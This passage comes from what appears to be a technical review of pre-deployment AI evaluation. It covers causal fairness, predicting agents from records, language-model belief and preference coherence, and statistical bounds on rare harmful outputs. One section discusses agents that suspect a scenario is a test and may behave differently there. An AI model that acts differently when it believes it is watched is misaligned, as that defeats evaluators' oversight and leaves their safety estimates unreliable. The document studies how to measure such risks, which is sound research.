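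Rosenblatt and Witter also propose that a fair predictor should keep the order of people within each group, which the third rule doesn't. In tests on several data sets, two simple methods that combine parity with keeping this order did better than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that one of the three was based on a misreading of the original proposal, since it only left out the group label. Keeping the order guarantees counterfactual fairness for a single trait only if people would have the same rank in either group ($\rho=1$), which is still a causal assumption.

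### Whether the question makes sense

A counterfactual in which a woman is of another race or sex is harder to define than one in which she reported a different level of pain, because so much else in her life would also have been different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone first has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and what counts as close to the real one.

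Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagrams themselves. They discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programs. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. The usual diagram has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst changes the applicant's sex and holds the department fixed.

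This assumes that each arrow in the diagram is a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same, a property called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare this to Catholicism, where Sunday mass and the role of the Pope are part of what the religion is, rather than effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to temple on Saturday instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In their view, the idea that mathematics is for men is similarly part of the social meaning of sex, so an analyst can't remove it from the diagram and assume that "sex" still has its other effects.

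In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) adds that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and condemns it. She concludes that finding a causal effect of race can't establish discrimination without an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair.

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat changing someone's race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva also dismisses the argument that race is too complex to be a cause. These replies answer the claim that race can't be manipulated, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't rely on that claim. They accept that someone could tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who rejects the Pope's authority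 and watch what happens, but they question what the result would mean.

An experiment can change only what the decision-maker perceives, rather than a person's race. Eloundou and colleagues cite the best-known experiment of this type, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious applications to employers. Applications with names such as Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. Name swaps for chatbots follow the same design, and the intervention on the text is well defined.

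The interpretation is less clear. *What is perceived when race is perceived* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines the common practice of treating the effect of perceived race as the effect of race, and then as discrimination in the legal sense. A name can suggest age, religion or social class as well as race. If a chatbot gives Lakisha simpler explanations than Emily because it associates Lakisha's name with less education, evaluators have to decide whether that counts as a reaction to race.

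Kusner and colleagues also describe a path-specific version of their criterion, which forbids only some of the ways group membership can influence a decision. In the Berkeley case, an analyst who thinks applicants choose their department freely could allow the path through department and forbid the direct path. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) considers whether this meets Kohler-Hausmann's challenge, and notes that the method still switches race between black and white at the top of a diagram and follows the effects down.

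Stomach pain can have different causes in women and men, so a health assistant that gives both the same reply could harm one of them. Evaluators could allow sex to affect the reply through anatomy but not through an assumption that women exaggerate their pain. To test this, they would have to separate the two influences within one reply, and they would need a moral argument for which influences to allow.

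## Predicting an AI system from its past behavior

In the methods so far, evaluators could run the candidate, and the environment was the main unknown. Sometimes they have only a record of what a system did and want to predict its choices in a new environment. To do that, they need to know the system's beliefs about what causes what. Bellot and colleagues work out how much past behavior can reveal about these beliefs, however long the record.

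They assume that the agent has an internal structural causal model and chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility is the quantity the agent tries to maximize, scaled here from 0 to 1. A belief is any probability that follows from the internal model. These terms describe the agent's behavior, not its internal workings.

A further assumption, called grounding, connects the internal model to the record. An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the results of each decision match what actually happens there. This is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. An evaluator who knows the results of every decision can then work out what the agent expects, and so what it will choose. The record must include the results of decisions the agent likes less, so the agent must have tried them at some point.

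### One record, two internal models

In an example by Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Whether a patient gets well also depends on blood pressure and on unrecorded background factors, which divide patients into five equally common types. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training. It also shows which would work if everyone had high blood pressure, according to each of two internal models the AI might have.

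| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works at high pressure, internal model 1 | Works at high pressure, internal model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B | B | B |
| 2 | Low | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Low | A | B | A |
| 4 | High | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Low | Neither | B | A |
| Success rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

In training, the agent prescribes B. Suppose a hospital wants to use the agent for patients who take another drug that keeps their blood pressure high. The agent would still prescribe B if it has internal model 1, but would switch to A if it has internal model 2. Both models produce the same behavior and results in training, so we can't tell from its training record which one the agent has.

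To see what the record does show, Bellot and colleagues calculate bounds on the preference gap, the difference between the utilities that the agent expects from two decisions. With $\sigma$ for the change in the environment and $\hat P$ for the agent's beliefs, it is

$$
\Delta_{B>A}=E_{\hat P}[Y\mid do(\sigma,B)]-E_{\hat P}[Y\mid do(\sigma,A)]
$$

For types 1 and 4 the extra drug makes no difference, because their blood pressure was already high. They make up 40% of patients, and the record shows that A works for half of them and B for all. It doesn't show how the other 60% would respond at high pressure, so the agent could believe that a treatment works for all of them or for none. It may therefore expect a success rate of 20% to 80% for A and 40% to 100% for B, which gives

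$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{B>A}&\ge 0.4-0.8=-0.4\\
\Delta_{A>B}&\ge 0.2-1.0=-0.8
\end{aligned}
$$

The evaluator could rule out A only if the lower bound on $\Delta_{B>A}$ were positive, meaning the agent must expect more from B than from A. Ruling out B would likewise require a positive lower bound on $\Delta_{A>B}$. Both lower bounds are negative, so the agent could choose either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

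### When a decision can be ruled out

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an evaluator can exclude a decision under a known intervention. If the agent has no other information about the patient and the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the evaluator can exclude A when

$$
P_B(Y=1,\text{high})\;>\;P_A(Y=1,\text{high})+1-P(\text{high})
$$

The left side is the lowest success rate that the agent could expect from B, and the right side is the highest it could expect from A. In the example, B works for every patient whose blood pressure is naturally high, and A works for half of them. With those rates, the evaluator could exclude A only if more than two thirds of the patients in training had high blood pressure. If the inequality fails, at least one internal model that fits the record would lead the agent to choose A, so a longer record of the same kind won't let the evaluator exclude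 A.

Records from other environments can help, provided the agent is grounded in them too. Suppose the new hospital will keep everyone's blood pressure high and put everyone on a low-salt diet. If only 20% of the original patients had both high pressure and a low-salt diet, the record leaves open how the other 80% would respond. Now suppose the agent also worked on a ward where everyone was on the diet and half the patients had high pressure. The ward's record leaves the response open for only 50% of its patients. Bellot and colleagues give a formula for choosing the best combination of environments for each comparison.

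If the agent instead learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, we can't exclude any decision, whatever the record contains. The agent might believe that everyone who used to have high pressure now has low pressure, and the reverse. Every patient would then be in a condition that the record doesn't cover for that patient, so the agent could expect one treatment to cure everybody and the other nobody. The preference gap can therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

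Data from the new environment restore some of the information. Suppose the agent moves to older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training, and that both the agent and the evaluator have the 90% figure. For patients with high blood pressure, the lower bound on B's advantage is then −0.56. The next table compares this result with the results of other changes to the example's assumptions.

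| What the evaluator assumes | B's advantage is at least | A's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding, and blood pressure set high | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but beliefs may differ from the real rates by up to 0.1 in total variation distance | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the top row, but the agent pursues a related goal of its own | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounding, and 90% of new patients have high pressure | −0.56 | −1.00 |
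| Grounding, and an unspecified change to blood pressure | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the third row, the agent uses its own definition of health, which classifies at least 90% of the patients who are actually healthy as healthy. If the evaluator knew nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the measured one, both bounds would be −1. Knowing part of the causal structure can instead narrow the range, for example knowing that no unrecorded factor influences both blood pressure and recovery after accounting for another recorded variable.

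### The agent's view of fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behavior can reveal that an agent considers its own decisions unfair or harmful. For fairness, they adapt Kusner and colleagues' criterion and define a fairness gap as the change in utility the agent would expect for a person, under the same decision, if that person had belonged to another group.

Suppose a treatment works for 70% of southerners. The agent could believe that it would have worked for all of these people, or none of them, had they been northerners, so the gap could be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points. Whatever the success rate, the range includes zero and is 100 points wide. An evaluator therefore can't tell from behavior whether an agent sees its decision as unfair or close to fair.

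The record is more informative about harm. A decision harms a patient if she would have been well under a baseline decision but isn't under this one. In the medical example, B works for 60% of patients in training and A for 40%. Compared with B, A must harm at least 20% of patients, and it can't harm more than the 60% for whom B works. A grounded agent's belief about the harm must therefore lie between 20% and 60%, and in both internal models it is 40% (types 1 and 2). These figures use the definition of harm in the theorem's proof, because the formula printed in the theorem bounds a different event, in which both decisions succeed.

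### Whether capable agents need a causal model

All of these results assume that the agent has a causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the main argument that a capable agent must have one. It proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs well under a large enough set of changes to that environment. A simple controller doesn't meet this condition. A thermostat, for example, regulates temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

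The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices, and the medical example can illustrate how. An evaluator tells the agent that a lottery will set each patient's blood pressure, high with probability $q$ and low otherwise. Under internal model 1, B is 60 points better at high pressure and A is 20 points better at low pressure. The agent is indifferent when

$$
q\times 0.6=(1-q)\times 0.2
$$

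so it prescribes A when $q$ is below 25% and B when it is above. The switching point reveals that B's advantage at high pressure is three times A's advantage at low pressure. Under internal model 2 the treatments are equally good at low pressure and A is better at high pressure, so the agent would prescribe A for every $q$ above zero.

With enough lotteries over enough variables, the points at which a perfect agent switches decisions almost always determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal performance, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion, and weak causal links may go undetected. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with only two hidden yes-or-no variables, Richens and Everitt confirmed that the errors shrink as the agent's performance improves.

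The theorem assumes that the agent performs well under interventions on every variable in the environment, and that the evaluator knows the agent's utility function. The proof covers only tasks, such as classification, in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment that determines its utility. It excludes conversations, where each reply affects the next message, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

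Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to extract a model of the environment from an agent that can pursue many goals, but also that an agent that looks only one step ahead may not need such a model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average and allows the agent to choose at random. In his method, the agent bets on how often an action will succeed in ten tries by choosing between two plans beforehand. The first plan wins if the action succeeds at most $k$ times, and the second wins if it succeeds more often. If the agent switches from the second plan to the first at about $k=7$, it must estimate the chance of success at roughly 70%.

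Nayebi also proves that these bets don't generally reveal strict counterfactuals, even if the agent plays perfectly. He points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must track distinctions its tasks never test. For example, a health assistant that has only dealt with adults could do its job perfectly without modeling how teenagers differ.

The theorem is hard for an evaluator to use because it assumes that the system is robust, which is what a test before release is supposed to establish. If a system did choose well under every change, its choices would follow from the true causal model of the environment, but the evaluator would still have to know that model to predict them.

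### Language models as utility maximizers

It is doubtful whether language models can be described as agents with one causal model and one utility function. There is better evidence that their beliefs fit one causal model than that their preferences fit one utility function.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked language models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and in a separate conversation asked them to make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability includes all the information about the diagnosis that the model uses in its decision, then adding the decision should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis based on that probability. In four medical settings it did, so the stated probabilities left out some of that information, but the improvement was small for the strongest models. The test doesn't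 assume that the models maximize utility exactly, and it allows for some randomness in their choices.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single belief could explain a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and asked 16 differently worded questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, while less capable models were much less predictable. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate when the kind of question or the subject was new.

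These results support the idea that strong models act on beliefs, but each belief concerned one yes-or-no question about a case as described, whereas Bellot and colleagues' approach requires a causal model that stays the same when the environment changes. Smolin and Wilder also found that an AI model's beliefs change considerably while it reasons, so its beliefs may differ between two runs on the same case.

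Preferences look less stable. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote three better and three worse versions of each of 100 statements about outcomes, then had models choose between every version and 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often after it has improved. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply rise with size. The standard is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions of a statement, including the original, counts as a failure.

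A model's coherent choices may also be a poor guide to its behavior in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models and predicted 94% of further choices correctly. They then asked each model to write essays and other texts for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared texts written for an outcome the model had ranked high with texts written for one it had ranked low. An agent that maximized the fitted utilities in every task would have tried harder for the preferred outcome, but the texts for that outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

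In economic choices, models can behave much more like the agents in the theory. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model answers with a single token, its choice follows a standard formula from economics in which options with higher utility are more likely to be chosen. The paper also describes training a model to have a known degree of risk aversion and accurately recovering that degree from choices the model hadn't seen in training. But it distinguishes being coherent about the economic content from ignoring irrelevant features of the question, and prediction in a new environment requires both.

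Even a model with the right information may not act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simple navigation tasks described in text, models often represented the situation and the value of actions more reliably than their behavior suggested. An evaluator who inferred beliefs from the models' actions would underestimate what the models knew.

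Bellot and colleagues allow for small lapses by assuming only that an agent reliably avoids decisions that are worse by more than some margin. If a system's goals change with the task or its actions don't follow from its beliefs, the bounds may be wrong, and an evaluator could rule out a dangerous decision that the system then makes. Bellot and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with systems in which feedback matters and systems trained never to take certain actions, regardless of utility.

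### Testing instead of watching

Evaluators of a language model can usually test it directly instead of relying only on its past behavior. They can describe patients with high blood pressure to the medical AI and see which treatment it prescribes. One such test distinguishes the two internal models in the example, which no amount of observation in the original environment could do. The bounds still help evaluators choose what to test, because they show which decisions past behavior doesn't determine.

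This kind of test shows what the AI chooses but not whether the choice is good. If the AI prescribes B, it may have internal model 1, but real patients may respond as in internal model 2. The evaluator has seen the same training results as the AI and can't tell which model is true without data from patients at high pressure.

The test also has to leave everything else about the situation unchanged, but a constructed environment may itself influence the agent. Zhou and Ackerman show that language models are sensitive to cues in a text. In their competition, a text won 76.8% of comparisons with an added plea for effort, 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and only 40.5% when it linked success to a harmful cause. Evaluators who test for dangerous behavior often have to put something harmful into the scenario, and this alone could make the model perform worse than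 it would in use.

The most obvious cue is that the situation looks like a test. Model outputs describe the situation as a possible test far more often in purpose-built tests than in replay. But replay covers only situations that have already occurred, so evaluators need to invent scenarios for new ones.

The reasoning about blood pressure applies here, with "the agent believes the situation is real" in place of "high blood pressure". Suppose an agent voices suspicion in 400 of 1,000 constructed runs and makes a dangerous choice in 6 of the other 600. If it had believed every run was real, it would have made that choice in between 6 and 406 runs, or 0.6% to 40.6%. Even this range assumes that the agent voices every suspicion it acts on. An evaluator could get a single estimate of 1% by assuming that, without suspicion, the agent would have made the dangerous choice as often in the 400 runs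 as it did in the other 600. But agents may be most suspicious of the scenarios that offer the most tempting opportunities for harm, in which case 1% would be too low.

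## Rare harms and the size of the sample

In the last example, the agent made a dangerous choice in 1% of the runs without suspicion, which is often enough to count. The failures that developers fear most may occur once in 10 million conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have ten such failures daily.

Rare harms are hard to estimate with any of the methods described so far. Replay can only count harms that occur in the replayed conversations. Importance weighting multiplies the harms in a log by weights, so if the log contains no harms, the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. A learned simulator that is off by half a percentage point is still useful for estimating a harm rate of 5%, but if the rate is one in a million, the same error is 5,000 times the rate itself.

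### When nothing goes wrong

If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n
$$

A million conversations without a failure therefore put an upper bound of 3 per million on the failure rate, which would allow up to 300 failures a day at the service above. The bound is this weak because a sample can easily miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears in a simulation of one million is $1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 10%.

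Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups. If only 2,000 of the million conversations came from people over 80, the upper bound for them is 1,500 per million. The same article warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before concluding anything from its absence.

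The trials also have to be independent. If the million conversations came from 50,000 people, and the failure depended entirely on the user, the bound would be 3/50,000, or 60 per million. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

### OpenAI's threshold for new misbehavior

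Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that they contained no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. To calculate that rate, they assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would find any kind with at least ten occurrences in the sample. They accepted a 5% chance of missing one or more of them, which leaves 0.5% for each kind. The threshold $\theta$ is the smallest rate for which

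$$
\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}\;\le\;\frac{0.05}{10}
$$

The left side is the probability of fewer than ten occurrences among $N$ samples. For rare events it depends almost entirely on the average number of occurrences, $N\theta$, and it falls to 0.5% when that average is about 20. With about 700,000 samples, the threshold is 20/700,000, or one case in 35,000 (0.00286%).

If one occurrence were enough and there were only one kind to find, the threshold would be 3/700,000, almost seven times lower. Requiring ten occurrences is more realistic, since auditors could easily overlook a single strange reply among 700,000 samples.

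The audit found nothing new, but the conclusion holds only if the audit always detects a behavior that occurs ten times. If it detects only half of the occurrences and ten detections are needed, the threshold doubles to 0.0057%. If it can't detect a behavior at all, no sample is large enough. The test also used conversations from after the release, so it can be used to check a forecast but not in place of one.

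### Sampling where failures are likely

Red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model fail, can find failures that a random sample would miss, but it doesn't show how often they occur in normal use. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, where about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Over 50 years, removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

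To get a rate, evaluators can oversample risky contexts and correct for this with weights. Suppose one in 1,000 of the health assistant's conversations mentions chest pain, and the candidate gives a dangerous answer in 0.2% of those and in no others. The overall rate is 2 per million, so a random sample of 20,000 conversations would probably contain no case. The evaluators instead replay 10,000 conversations about chest pain and 10,000 others. Each conversation's weight is its group's real share divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for chest pain and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for the rest. With the 20 dangerous answers they would expect to find, the estimate is

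$$
\frac{20\times 0.002+0\times 1.998}{20{,}000}=2\text{ per million}
$$

The method is precise only about contexts that evaluators already suspect. The 20 cases give a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 per million, but only if the other conversations are safe. A sample of 10,000 of those with no failures would still leave an upper bound of 300 per million, and one dangerous answer in that sample would raise the estimate from 2 to 102 per million.

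An algorithm can look for contexts where failures are more common. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems. On a problem about colored golf balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns from early failures which values to oversample, and it needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The method needs some failures to learn from, and the researchers left out cases where they had seen too few.

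Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this approach for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular token, using tokens whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running the model on over 4 billion random inputs, and gave each estimation method 65,536 runs. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that favored the token, then weighted the results to correct for oversampling those inputs.

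Such a search fails if it can't find an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, although the code's probability is easy to calculate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often returns an estimate of exactly zero, which an evaluator could mistake for safety. An alternative fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates into its tail. This was less accurate in Wu and Hilton's tests, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the probability, which may be acceptable when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

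### Rare replies to the same question

A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

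To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They draw $k$ replies from this version and weight them:

$$
\hat p(c)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(r_i\mid c)}{q(r_i\mid c)}\,g(c,r_i)
$$

Here $\pi$ is the original model's probability of a reply, $q$ is the unsafe version's, and $g$ is 1 if the grader marks the reply as harmful. If 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is on average 1/2,000 as likely as the unsafe version to write them, the estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

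These are the importance weights of off-policy evaluation, which failed for free text because two models rarely write the same reply. Angell and colleagues avoid this by keeping the unsafe version of the model similar to the original. For example, the unsafe version can write only the beginning of a reply. The original model then writes the rest, so the ratio for that part is 1. Their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

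The weights still require overlap, so the unsafe version must be able to write every harmful reply that the original could. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered single replies by models that don't reason before answering.

The estimates also depend heavily on wording. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about belittling someone over their gender was 5 in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in 1,000 with the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. The first figure is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, and even a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

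Evaluators without access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into less rare steps. If one prompt in ten exceeds a first level of severity, and one in ten of those exceeds the next, then after six such levels only one prompt in a million remains. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this technique to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. The researchers generated the prompts artificially with the help of another model's vocabulary, and they state that the resulting probabilities are a common reference for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

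### From a small sample to deployment scale

The most dangerous of 100,000 queries is usually worse than the most dangerous of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much worse. They start from each query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The key assumption is that, for high scores,

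$$
\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b
$$

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, implies such a line for a large class of distributions, but the scores from a given set of queries may not follow one of them. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample, then set $S(\psi)=1/n$ to forecast the worst of $n$ queries.

In a hypothetical case, the first two rows below come from a sample and the last two from the line.

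| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The probability rises from 10^−6 to 10^−4, then to 10^−2.7 and 10^−1.8. Each tenfold increase in queries reduces the magnitude of the exponent by a third.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most of the tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes only one run per query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50×. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared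 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The line is fitted to ten queries, so another sample could give quite a different forecast. The tests also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while a large service may need six. Angell and colleagues forecast accurately with their own estimates of $p$, but they randomly split rewordings of the same questions between the sample and the test, which makes forecasting easier.

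Most importantly, Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the later queries from the same source. A line fitted to the worst queries from adults contains no information about teenagers. The same problem arises if the candidate can do something new, such as order medicines, because no user asks for it in the stored conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even oversampling would not be enough if new abilities create risks that old conversations don't elicit.

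Evaluators can write their own requests to order medicines, but then they have to guess how common such requests will be. If the candidate responds dangerously to 1% of these requests, the overall rate of dangerous responses is 1 per million conversations when the requests make up one conversation in 10,000, and 100 per million when they make up one in 100.

### Stating a risk figure

Zhao recommends that a claim about failures specify the users, the version of the service, the unit of counting, the severity and the strength of the evidence. In one example, a company accepts a version of its billing assistant only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. About 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would meet this standard. But Zhao notes that more observations don't correct for an unrepresentative sample or a biased grader. A single interval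 based on the sample size doesn't account for either problem, so developers should report sampling error, grader error and identification bounds separately.

Grader error matters most when the behavior is rare. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous replies that the grader flags and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate $p$ and the true rate $\theta$ are related by

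$$
p=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta),\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}
$$

A grader that wrongly flags one in 5,000 harmless replies will flag about 200 in a million replies even if none are harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction for such errors to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

Suppose the health company replays a million conversations with adults and the grader flags 200 replies. Experts read all 200 and confirm that 150 are dangerous, so $f$ is about 50 per million. In an earlier test, the grader caught 80% of the old model's dangerous replies. The estimated rate of dangerous replies is then 150/0.8, or about 188 per million.

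The company can't be sure that the 80% applies to the candidate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a grader's error rates don't generally carry over from one AI agent to another, and recommends reporting a range when the calibration data don't cover the new agent. The company considers anything from 60% to 90% possible. It also expects 5% of future conversations to be with teenagers, who are missing from the sample.

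Each range in the table varies one source of uncertainty and holds the others at 150 confirmed cases, 80% caught, and the same rate for teenagers as for adults.

| Source of uncertainty | Dangerous replies per million | What would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 160 to 220 | More conversations with adults |
| Grader error | 170 to 250 | Expert labels for the candidate's replies, including unflagged ones |
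| Identification bounds for teenagers | 180 to 50,000 | Conversations with teenagers |

The last range assumes nothing about teenagers, so all or none of the replies they get could be dangerous. An estimate of harm would also need bounds on what users do after reading the replies.

Replaying 100 million conversations with adults would narrow the first range to about 185–190 but leave the upper end of the last range at 50,000. If experts instead read the candidate's replies in 3,000 independent conversations with teenagers and found none dangerous, the 95% upper bound for teenagers would be 1,000 per million. The upper end of the last range would then fall to about 230, provided the teenagers in the test ask the same kinds of questions as those who later use the service.
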